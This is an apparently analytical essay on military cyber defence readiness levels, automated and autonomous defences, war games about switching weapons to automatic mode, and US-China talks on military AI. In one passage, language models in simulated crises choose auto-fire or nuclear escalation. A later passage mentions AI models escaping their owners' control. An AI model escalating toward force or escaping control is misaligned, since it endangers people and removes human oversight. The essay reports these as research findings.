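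US Cyber Command now runs the scale, which it calls Cyberspace Protection Conditions, or CPCON. A U.S. Air Force Academy (2017) poster from July of that year still used the old name. Some descriptions of the new scale conflict. Joint Base San Antonio's *CPCON Card* keeps the wording of the old levels. Sheppard AFB's *Network Incident Reporting Aid*, a poster from an Air Force base in Texas, instead lists which functions are protected at each level, and at level 5 it names only critical ones. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (Timmons, Lukaszewski and colleagues, 2025) says that level 5 permits all network functions, though it agrees with the poster that critical functions have priority at level 1. A foreign analyst who learned that the Americans had gone to CPCON 3 would need to know what that meant at a particular base.

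### A warning sign the military tried to hide

The Joint Chiefs treated a change of level as a clue that an adversary could use, and told commanders to protect it. Under the 2006 rules, commanders were to raise the level before an operation or exercise began, early enough to complete at least one cycle of checks, so an adversary that took a raised level as preparation for some military activity would often have been right.

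Strategic Command's solution was to have regional and local commanders raise levels at random as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command raises its level before each of its four operations a year and once for some other reason. An observer who sees a raised level can be 80% sure that an operation is coming. If the command adds 12 random increases, only 4 of 17 precede an operation:

4 / (4 + 1 + 12) ≈ 24%

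Random increases in the cyber defence level also train administrators, but they take work. They suit a single base better than the whole department, because a department-wide change affects millions of users and soon gets into the newspapers.

The level is also hard to hide from anyone who has already broken in. San Antonio's card tells users to check that their computer displays the current CPCON when they log on, so a hacker with control of one ordinary account might be able to read the level from the screen. The hacker might also notice administrators checking accounts more often.

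### The increases of 2006 and 2008

On 17 November 2006 Strategic Command raised the Defense Department from INFOCON 5 to INFOCON 4. The Washington Times (2006) connected this with an intrusion at the Naval War College, detected two days earlier, that had forced the college to shut down its network. American defence officials blamed China for the intrusion. The order covered 12,000 networks and 5 million computers, and required users to change their passwords.

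A spokesman for the task force that ran the military's networks denied any connection with the college and said only that levels reflect political and social events around the world, according to Nextgov's *DOD bars use of HTML e-mail, Outlook Web Access* (2006). An internal message mentioned "continuing and sophisticated threats". The task force also blocked e-mail written in HTML, the code used for web pages, because it can carry harmful programs. Some weeks later, Strategic Command had no plans to lower the level, OODA Loop reported.

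An analyst in Beijing could have taken the increase as a reply to the intrusion, as a precaution after North Korea's nuclear test five weeks earlier, or as preparation for an American operation. Nobody has published evidence showing which explanation Chinese officials believed, or whether they paid attention to the increase.

Strategic Command raised the cyber defence level again in 2008, when a worm called agent.btz spread through military networks on USB drives. Officials could not say at first whether a lone hacker or the Russian government had made it. In 2010 William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that some people involved in the clean-up were not convinced. Strategic Command could not find out how many computers the department had. It could still order its own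 staff to stop using USB drives, because that did not require knowing who was responsible.

There is no public record of how any adversary read this change, the 2006 increase, or any other known change of INFOCON or CPCON. The documents show only what American officers feared an adversary would infer.

### Shields Up

In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a notice called "Shields Up", which urged all American organisations to strengthen their defences. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, told companies to be on "the most heightened level of alert that they can be", quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Increase in Cyber Threats Make Restaurant QR Codes a Bad Idea* (2022). She recalled NotPetya, destructive software that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread around the world. US agencies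 had not identified a specific threat to American targets.

CISA could not order private companies to do anything, and its notice had no numbered levels. Unlike an INFOCON change, the notice was public from the start, so Russian officials could read exactly what CISA was asking for. CISA asked for ordinary measures such as installing updates and watching for intruders, which gave Russian analysts little reason to suspect an attack. How they interpreted the notice is unknown.

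The "Shields Up" notice was harder to end than to issue. In June 2022 Jen Easterly, the head of CISA, and Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, wrote that it was the new normal. An adversary has little reason to react to a warning that never ends, and companies may also stop paying attention to it.

U.S. Cyber Command was doing less visible work at the same time. It said in April 2022 that it had sent a team to work alongside Ukrainians on their networks and had increased its pace of operations when the invasion began. Its "hunt forward" teams look for intruders in partner countries' networks, at those countries' invitation. Moscow could have learned about such a team by noticing that its own hackers had lost access.

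### Three places where software can act

Defensive software can act inside its owner's network, at the border of that network, or inside someone else's. Acting inside someone else's network requires much more information about the attacker than acting inside the owner's, and carries a greater risk of alarming an adversary.

Timmons and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested software that closes off parts of its owner's own network. They wrote that the Navy's methods for carrying out CPCON orders were largely manual and inconsistent, and built a prototype to automate them on a small test network. In one test, the network was at level 4 when a computer began flooding a server with requests. The software limited that computer's traffic and recommended a higher level. An operator then raised the network to level 3, and the software blocked web traffic to and from a less important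 part of the network and started watching the main servers for suspicious behaviour.

When a web server tried to make an unusual outside connection, the software cut it off without asking anyone. It then recommended level 2 and, once the operator agreed, isolated the entire less important part of the network.

The operator approved each change of level, but the order for level 3 also authorised software to watch the servers and isolate one later. Raising a cyber defence level can therefore activate an automated system, just as switching an air defence battery to automatic mode does. Timmons and colleagues suggest that a report of a single suspicious website might lead to no action at a low level, but at a higher level might make the software block that site across the whole network.

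An outside adversary would see some computers stop responding. Spies already inside might lose their access and suspect they had been caught. Neither would have much reason to think an attack was beginning, though spies who expected to lose their access for good might hurry to use it first.

Blocking traffic at the border is just as easy to justify as defence, and the sending side can see the block because its connections fail. Blocking a few addresses looks routine, but if a government suddenly cut its whole country off from the internet, engineers around the world would notice within minutes, and the step could look like preparation for an attack. NotPetya damaged companies in many countries, including Russia, so a state about to release similar malware would have good reason to block traffic at its border first. In 2019, Russia held exercises in running its part of the internet separately.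 Moscow said they were meant to protect against being cut off, but the ability would also help an attacker.

Software that acts inside the adversary's systems might delete a hacker's tools, disable the server sending the attack, or do wider damage. The target may see an intruder in its own network and not know that its rival's software was responding to an attack.

| Where the software acts | What the other side can see | Could it look like the start of an attack? |
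| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside its owner's network | Lost access, or computers that stop answering | Hardly, unless the whole military does it at once |
| At the border | Failed connections, visible to everyone if a country cuts itself off | Rarely for a few addresses, more easily for a whole country |
| Inside the adversary's systems | An intruder, deleted files or a failed server | Yes, because it may be one |

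### MonsterMind

In August 2014 *Wired* published James Bamford's interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) the year before. Snowden described MonsterMind, a program the agency was developing to constantly search internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign cyberattack, and block the attack before it entered the United States. He said it would also be able to strike back with no human involved.

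Bamford pointed out that automatic blocking was nothing new. Snowden worried about the counterattack because attackers often send their traffic through computers in other countries. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, he said, and the American software might then hit a Russian hospital. He also objected that the program would need access to almost all private communications entering the United States.

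The NSA declined to comment. No document about MonsterMind has been published, so everything publicly known about it comes from Snowden. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agency finished it or gave it the ability to counterattack. Automatic counterattacks would have been hard to reconcile with a 2012 presidential directive, also leaked by Snowden, that required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced that directive with a classified one that reportedly gave commanders more freedom.

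The danger Snowden described is real whether or not MonsterMind existed. In February 1998, while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Software that struck back at the apparent source would have hit a company in a friendly Gulf state during a military build-up.

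Attackers can also plant false clues about who they are. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea had copied features of North Korean software, and analysts took some time to recognise the deception. If a third country knew that one side's software would strike back automatically, it could set off a clash by imitating that side's rival. Even software that traced 99.9% of attacks correctly would hit ten wrong targets a year if it replied to 10,000 attacks, and in a crisis the owner of one of those targets might be looking for signs of an attack.

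The Joint Chiefs wrote in 1999 that defenders usually would not know who was attacking until afterwards, and must be able to act without knowing. That is sound advice for closing a network or blocking an address, since both work no matter who is attacking. But an automatic counterattack works only if the software has identified the right target, so this uncertainty is a strong argument against it.

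### Intrusions meant as defence

The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that cyber operations can alarm an adversary even without automation. Breaking into a well-defended network takes months, so a state that may want to attack in a crisis has to get in long beforehand. States also break into foreign networks for defence, because the best way to learn how an adversary's hackers work is to watch them from inside their own networks. A government that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell these purposes apart, and access gained for spying can later be used to attack. It therefore has reason to assume the worst and break into its rival's networks in turn, creating a security dilemma.

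In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis or war. The agencies inferred this motive partly from the targets, which held little of interest to spies. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, American officials who met Chinese diplomats in Geneva later that year took the diplomats' remarks as an indirect warning about Taiwan. Beijing has publicly denied involvement.

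Erica Lonergan, a political scientist who worked on American cyber strategy, and others reply that states have been breaking into each other's networks for decades and have seldom escalated as a result. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), which she wrote with Shawn Lonergan, gives several reasons. A government that wants to hit back through cyberspace may not yet have access to a suitable target. It can't be sure its attack will work, and most attacks do limited damage. Leaders are also reluctant to answer a computer failure with bombs.

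In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), the Lonergans argue that cyber operations can even help calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead. This response killed no one, and Iran did not retaliate in a way that led to war.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Buchanan writes mainly about fear and mistrust, which can grow for years without a war. The Lonergans looked at what governments did after discovering an intruder, and found that they rarely responded with military force. But most of their evidence comes from peacetime or limited confrontations, when people had time to decide how to respond. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argued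 that cyber operations may relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm but become dangerous in an acute crisis, when an early attack on an adversary's networks would be most useful.

The American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 support that warning. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Cyber Command one of the "first movers", according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). He said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, leaving Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively". *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the strikes as one of a series of recent US operations that combined cyber capabilities with military force.

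This is consistent with the Lonergans' argument, because the cyber operations accompanied a war that leaders had already decided to fight. But governments watching the strikes learned that when American hackers interfere with air defence sensors, bombers may soon follow. If software automatically disabled such a sensor during a crisis, perhaps because an attack seemed to come from the same network, the sensor's owner could reasonably conclude that an air strike had begun. There is no public record of an automatic counterattack between states, so the reassuring history of cyber operations covers only those that people chose to carry out.

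### Automated defence by AI, and the rules for it

Automated attacks have strengthened the case for faster defence. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported in November 2025 that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. According to the company, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a few points. A defender who needs an hour to approve each step will often respond too late to such an attack.

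Most of the AI systems that governments have openly supported for cyber defence work within their owners' networks. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. Joint Base San Antonio describes Air Force software that automatically removes unapproved programs from the service's own computers. Neither gives a rival much reason for alarm, since both affect only the owner's network.

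Under a law passed in May 2025, the Japanese government may use software to automatically sort internet traffic passing through Japan and pick out signs of attacks. The police and the armed forces may also enter and disable servers being used for a serious attack, including servers abroad, but they normally need approval from an independent panel first. Japan has published both its willingness to act in other countries' systems and the human check on doing so, which gives a rival some basis for interpreting what it sees.

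American policy is harder to read. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, so its rules on human judgement do not cover software that attacks other software. The separate rules for cyber operations are mostly secret. No government has published a policy that lets software strike inside foreign networks without human approval, but few have publicly ruled it out. Some experts have proposed requiring a human decision for every cyberattack.

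## War games in which players set or had to read a level of autonomy

There is almost no public record of how governments have interpreted a rival's switch to automatic mode. Researchers have tried to study this with war games, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis and organisers announce the results of each move. In some games players chose how much freedom to give an automated system, and in others they had to interpret a rival's action.

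How much we can learn from a game depends partly on who plays the adversary. If a live team plays it, the game can show either side misreading the other. If the organisers write the adversary's moves in advance, it can show only how the players misread the adversary.

### Missile defences on automatic near the Senkaku Islands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) used a war game with live teams to explore how autonomous weapons might change a conventional conflict. In the scenario, China had become the strongest power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

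Junichi Fukuda retold the game move by move in December 2020 in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much.
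2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous. China watched and did nothing else.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China took a harder line and used submarines, AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank.
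5. The United States and Japan sent out forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets around the islands. The fleets defended themselves but suffered damage and casualties, and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

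The game ended there, though the American side said it would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

The second move comes closer than anything else in these games to a live test of activation. RAND reported that players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. In Fukuda's account, the signal had very little effect. China's players did not treat it as preparation for an attack, and it did not deter them, since their next step was a blockade. They may have seen the setting as an ordinary part of an exercise, or cared only that the ships were there. A real Chinese fleet would have had trouble detecting the setting.

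RAND also reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to see where this happened in Fukuda's sequence of events. The American and Japanese players sank the submarine after deciding that China had gone too far, and China's missile attack was a retaliation. The escalation seems to have come more from the strangeness of the machines' choices than from their speed. A human admiral might have explained a one-ship blockade as a warning, but the Americans had no idea how to interpret the AI's.

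Unmanned targets also made it easier to start shooting. Wong said the designers had wondered whether robots might end up destroying each other while nobody cared. Something like this happened for two moves, as China destroyed a cargo ship and several aircraft without killing anyone. But those losses led the allies to go after the submarine, and Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

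RAND attributed the outcome to who made the decisions and who was in the line of fire. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines took most of the risks. RAND thought this was safer, because people can stop to think and the loss of a drone gives less reason to retaliate. China did the reverse, leaving decisions to software while its crews were at sea. But the safer arrangement also left the allies reacting to China for most of the game. A government that drew this lesson might hand more decisions to machines to avoid falling behind.

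RAND called the report exploratory, and it is weak evidence of what China would do. Other players might have used the same forces quite differently. Nobody replayed the crisis with the ships' defences under manual control, so it is unclear whether the automatic setting affected China's choices. RAND also judged more generally that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If so, a rival that relies on software to interpret a state's behaviour may not recognise a return to manual control as an attempt to calm the crisis.

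### A request from a carrier commander

Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues at Stanford University designed a game centred on the decision to activate automated military systems, and ran it between August 2023 and November 2024. The Hoover Institution's archive lists it under their names as *AI GONE AWRY Game*. That title would have given away the second half of the game, and the players' slides used the more neutral *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (Hoover Institution, 2023).

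The slides describe a crisis over Taiwan in 2026. Washington has promised the island advanced missiles, and American analysts warn that integrating them will require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers there. China has responded with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States has sent the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* and its escorts. Chinese fishing boats that work as a maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships, while Chinese fighters fly over the ships and repeatedly lock on with their missile systems. The militia fires light weapons at an American helicopter flying to a damaged destroyer. No one is hurt, and the American commander decides not to shoot back.

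The crews are overworked and, according to the slides, defences operated by people cannot respond quickly enough. The commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. The ships can run it with a human approving each shot or fully autonomously. Full autonomy makes them 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because they can engage targets faster.

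Only the president can authorise the system. The players, as deputy heads of the main national security departments, must recommend what to do. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. The first two are reasons to choose the faster setting, and the third is a reason to be careful with it.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, list the orders that teams could recommend. They could choose more than one:

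- fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate
- hold fire unless fired upon
- hold fire without the president's approval
- put the automated defences on auto-fire, so that the AI chooses the target and fires
- put the automated defences on manual firing control, so that the AI chooses the target and a human fires
- have a human choose the target and fire
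- hold fire at all costs

The organisers randomly varied what they told teams about the system's accuracy and its crew's training. They told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others that the figure was 95 to 99 percent. They also told some teams that the crew had only basic training, much of it on computers, and others that the crew was well trained and had practised under great stress.

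If the system had to judge 300 encounters with Chinese boats and aircraft over a few days, it would get 45 to 90 of them wrong at 70 to 85 percent accuracy, and 3 to 15 wrong at 95 to 99 percent. Some of these errors would be missed threats, and others would be fishing boats treated as threats.

The study's 214 players came from the armed forces, government, intelligence agencies and universities, and played in 48 teams. Neither accuracy nor crew training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. Perhaps the teams cared more about who would answer for a mistake than about how often one would happen. The game was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If the organisers split the teams evenly, about 24 got each version, and a standard test on groups of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 40 percentage points.

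### A second move that ignored the first

In the second half of the game, the president has switched on the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer in the AI-controlled network opens fire on militia boats near the carrier group and kills many on board. Chinese social media users call the dead fishermen heroes and demand that Beijing punish the United States. American allies wait to see what Washington does. The organisers told every team that the system had not worked as intended.

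The teams then received one of two versions of China's response, again chosen at random by the organisers. In one, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and Beijing declares the seas around the island to be its internal waters. In the other, China denounces the shooting, announces live-fire exercises and calls for calm. The calmer version was slightly inconsistent, since Chinese boats were still crowding the carrier group in one line and had gone in another.

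The Chinese response had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations. So, at least in a game, experienced Americans pay attention to how an adversary behaves after an accident, and a rival that wants to contain the damage has some chance of getting that across.

But the game cannot show how Beijing would interpret the activation. The fishermen died whether a team had ordered the crew to hold fire at all costs or had chosen auto-fire. The organisers wrote the Chinese reaction as a response to those deaths, and nothing in the story suggests that China knew the system was on before it fired. The first half can provide evidence about which Americans would switch on such a system, and under what conditions.

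Even that evidence is partial, because Lamparth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare people with language models. They did check whether teams were consistent. Of the teams that chose aggressive orders in the first half, 94 percent also chose aggressive ones in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that first chose restrained orders. But they counted any order that involved selecting targets as aggressive, even if a human did everything, so the figures do not separate the teams that chose auto-fire from the more cautious ones.

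### The same choice, from the Chinese side

In autumn 2025 the journalist Joshua Keating took part in a version of the game in which Washington staffers and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. His Vox article, *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating 2026), describes a nearly identical dilemma. A Chinese naval commander asks to turn on an AI system that coordinates the defences of all the ships in the region. The system has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but has never been in combat.

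Keating's group advised turning the system on with a human approving each shot. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, despite the organisers' assurances that the system was reliable, and continued to do so as the crisis got worse.

It did not help them. A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people on board. American politicians called for revenge, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and President Trump was reportedly close to an alliance with the island. The malfunction was again scripted, but it suggests a drawback of keeping a human in the loop. If Beijing had announced beforehand that an officer must approve every shot, Washington would have had good reason to think an officer had approved this one, and Beijing would have lost the excuse that a machine made the mistake.

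In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, people took a computerised launch threat at least as seriously as one from a leader. But if officials are as reluctant as the groups were to hand over the decision to fire, an adversary who knows this should be sceptical when a government says it has done so.

I would not apply the result to every automated defence, because automatic mode was an unusually unattractive choice in the game. No missiles were in the air, and many of the likely targets were fishing boats. Navies have been more willing to use automatic mode for short-range guns such as Phalanx. The players were also advisers in a conference room, and a ship's crew under attack might be less patient.

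### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues gave the American version of the game to three OpenAI models, all now outdated. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 or GPT-4o to choose auto-fire and to fire at the Chinese vessels. Adding the president's priorities to its instructions made it choose both more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to let the AI choose targets while a human fired, and did so more often than the human teams. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to treat them as stand-ins for particular people. More recently, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. According to Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026),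 at least one side made nuclear signals in 95 percent of Payne's games, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent, and strategic nuclear threats followed in 76 percent. Panda and Reddie attribute this to the models' training text, which covers coercion and deterrence much more than backing down. League and Dawson, writing for War on the Rocks in September 2026, suspect the design of the games instead. Their own AI players, which had no specified goals and could describe their moves freely rather than choose from a menu as in Payne's games, mostly avoided war. They say they ran too few games to tell which explanation is right, or which of the two changes mattered.

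### A rival whose algorithms are a mystery

Players in the Hoover game decided what to do with their own system. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two games in which players instead faced a rival that used AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, which has a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear power like Green, is in a dispute with Orange over territory at sea. The organisers invented the countries so that players would not rely on their existing views of China or Russia.

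The organisers randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and that the two sides were roughly level. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance so that the crisis would worsen every round.

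| Round | What Purple State did | Players who knew about its AI | Players who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Put pressure on Orange State | Chose more of the mildest steps | Chose more mid-level steps |
| 2 | Fired cruise missiles at Orange bases, killing four Green advisers | Leaned towards disrupting how Purple's leaders make decisions | Leaned towards hitting Purple's weapons |
| 3 | Hit Green and Orange forces with large conventional strikes and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Ordered limited strikes | Ordered a stronger conventional attack |

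In the first round, players picked three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomatic to military steps. The average severity of their choices hardly differed between the groups, but players who knew about Purple's AI chose ten of the mildest steps, against four in the other group, because they thought its networks would pick up even a weak signal. Players who did not know about the AI chose 23 mid-level steps, against 14, partly to test what Purple could do and how determined it was.

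Nixon's officials faced a similar problem in 1969, when their "little twitches" were too faint for Moscow to answer. A government that does not know what its rival can detect may send a stronger signal to make sure it is noticed, and the rival may take the extra strength as a sign of intent.

Both groups wanted to watch Purple more closely, and both worried that its automated warning systems might misinterpret the additional surveillance. Some players argued that this was unlikely because wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so software that had learned from past data should not readily conclude that an attack was coming. This argument follows Bayes' rule, and it is sound if the designers let the software give full weight to how rare wars are. Designers who mainly fear missing an attack may not allow that, just as the KGB did not give it full weight when it praised the report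 on blood donors.

In the second round, players worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its software would keep advising its leaders using old information and the advice would get worse. CSIS warns more generally against blinding an adversary that might have a system like the Soviet Dead Hand.

Only the third round produced a statistically significant difference. Players who knew about Purple's AI held back, and some said they were signalling to its algorithms as well as its leaders. Players who did not know argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a blow hard enough to make Purple stop. By then every player thought that Purple was hostile and that the crisis was about to escalate, so uncertainty about its AI did not start the fighting, but it seems to have made players fight harder. The two groups did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

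This suggests that a hidden automatic mode may be more dangerous during a war than before one, but I would treat this as tentative. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and even if none of the differences were real, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more non-Americans.

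CSIS went further and took the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. The games were not set up to test that, because no group faced a rival without AI. The players also kept every decision in human hands, so the games provide no evidence about what happens when a state switches a system to automatic mode.

### Missiles moved for safety and a submarine nobody saw

The clearest misreading in any of these games came from an older simulation that had live teams on both sides but no automated weapons. The Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), which the Pentagon has released in censored form, describes this one-day exercise, held in Washington on 15 July 2014. Academics, military officers and the group's staff played the United States, China and Japan in an imaginary war set in 2020. A separate control team decided the results of the fighting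 and what each side could learn through intelligence.

The war began with a night landing in which China seized two Japanese islands with 90,000 to 100,000 inhabitants. Early on, the Chinese team moved some of its DF-31 intercontinental nuclear missiles out of their bases and into hiding to protect them from attack. American intelligence noticed the missiles leaving, and the American team concluded that China was deliberately showing its resolve. It responded by sending ballistic missile submarines out of port.

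In the next move, the Chinese team did want to send a signal. It deployed its ballistic missile submarines to the Bohai Sea, off northern China, expecting the Americans to notice and take this as a sign of determination. The American team received no intelligence about the submarines and never knew about the signal.

The American players mistook a precaution for a signal and missed a signal that was meant for them. The first error is more informative because they made it themselves, with accurate information. The second depended on the control team's ruling about what American intelligence would see, so it shows only that a signal can be missed. A switch to automatic mode could be misread or missed in the same way. It is even less visible than a submarine putting to sea, so a government that wants a rival to notice would probably have to announce it.

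Because the American team took the missile movements as a show of resolve, it responded with a matching step. If it had taken them as preparation for a launch, it might have considered striking first. The nuclear side of the crisis escalated little further, and China's only public nuclear display was a test of a shorter-range missile that could reach Japan but not the United States.

The conventional side went much worse, and neither country managed to tell the other where its threshold was. China's players had avoided American forces, thinking this would keep the United States out of the war. They did not realise that attacking a Japanese target (name redacted) was enough to bring it in. The Americans then struck the Chinese mainland, which China's players had privately set as their red line.

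The alliance was also slow. Washington wanted Japan to fire first, partly to see whether China was willing to fight the United States as well, while Tokyo looked for ways to draw the Americans in. Meanwhile, China continued its planned operations and reinforced the islands. The Long Term Strategy Group suggested studying how the allies could respond faster. Automatic responses agreed in advance would be one way, but in this game they would have committed both governments before either had worked out what China wanted.

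As losses mounted, the players cared less about strategy. Japan's team attacked a Chinese aircraft carrier because it needed a political victory after its humiliation on the islands, and China's team refused to give up the islands even after it could no longer reinforce them. Most participants doubted that either side could have found a way out of the conflict.

Players in a more recent tabletop game considered how to prevent such a crisis from starting by accident. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran the game with the Hoover Institution to study encounters between Chinese and allied drones and unmanned ships. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to sign up, or signed up and then ignored them.

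## What the United States and China have agreed, and proposed rules on activation

No public agreement between governments requires a state to tell a rival when it puts a weapon into automatic mode. Over three meetings since late 2024, the American and Chinese presidents have discussed the related questions of who decides to launch nuclear weapons, how to warn each other of AI accidents and, according to one American official, whether people must take part in military decisions.

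### Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American summary quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Neither president signed anything. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

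The 2024 Biden-Xi statement does not specify when the human has to decide. Under Perimeter, a leader would have issued the preliminary command and an officer in a bunker would later have turned a key, so a Soviet official could have cited two human decisions. In the fully automatic version that Oleg Belyakov wanted in 1985, people would still have chosen to switch the system on. Most readers would think the statement rules out such a system, but a government that wanted one could argue that activation was the human decision. The statement also does not require either government to announce that it has activated an automated system.

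### The incident channel of September 2026

Shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of national security incidents involving AI.

The two governments then described the outcome differently. According to Lonergan, the American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese summary of the presidents' meeting mentioned continuing the dialogue and preventing the misuse of AI, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported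 that both governments had confirmed the channel and would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Much about the channel is still undecided or secret. Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its AI models is involved in a serious incident. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

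Bessent's description fits an AI model that escapes its owner's control better than it fits a destroyer's air defences. A captain who switches Aegis to automatic has no incident to report, because nothing has gone wrong. If the ship then shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, Washington would have to explain it, but it is unclear whether either side would count this as an AI incident. The separate work on military communications might be more useful here, since naval officers would have the facts.

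### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described it in three ways:

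- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These readings would have quite different effects on a ship's gun. If a human must be involved in any military decision, a Phalanx in automatic mode breaks the understanding when it picks a target and fires, unless a sailor who is watching and ready to stop it counts as involved. If the limit covers only major military actions, shooting down one missile probably falls below it. If people need only launch the operation, the admiral's order sending the fleet to sea is enough to meet the requirement.

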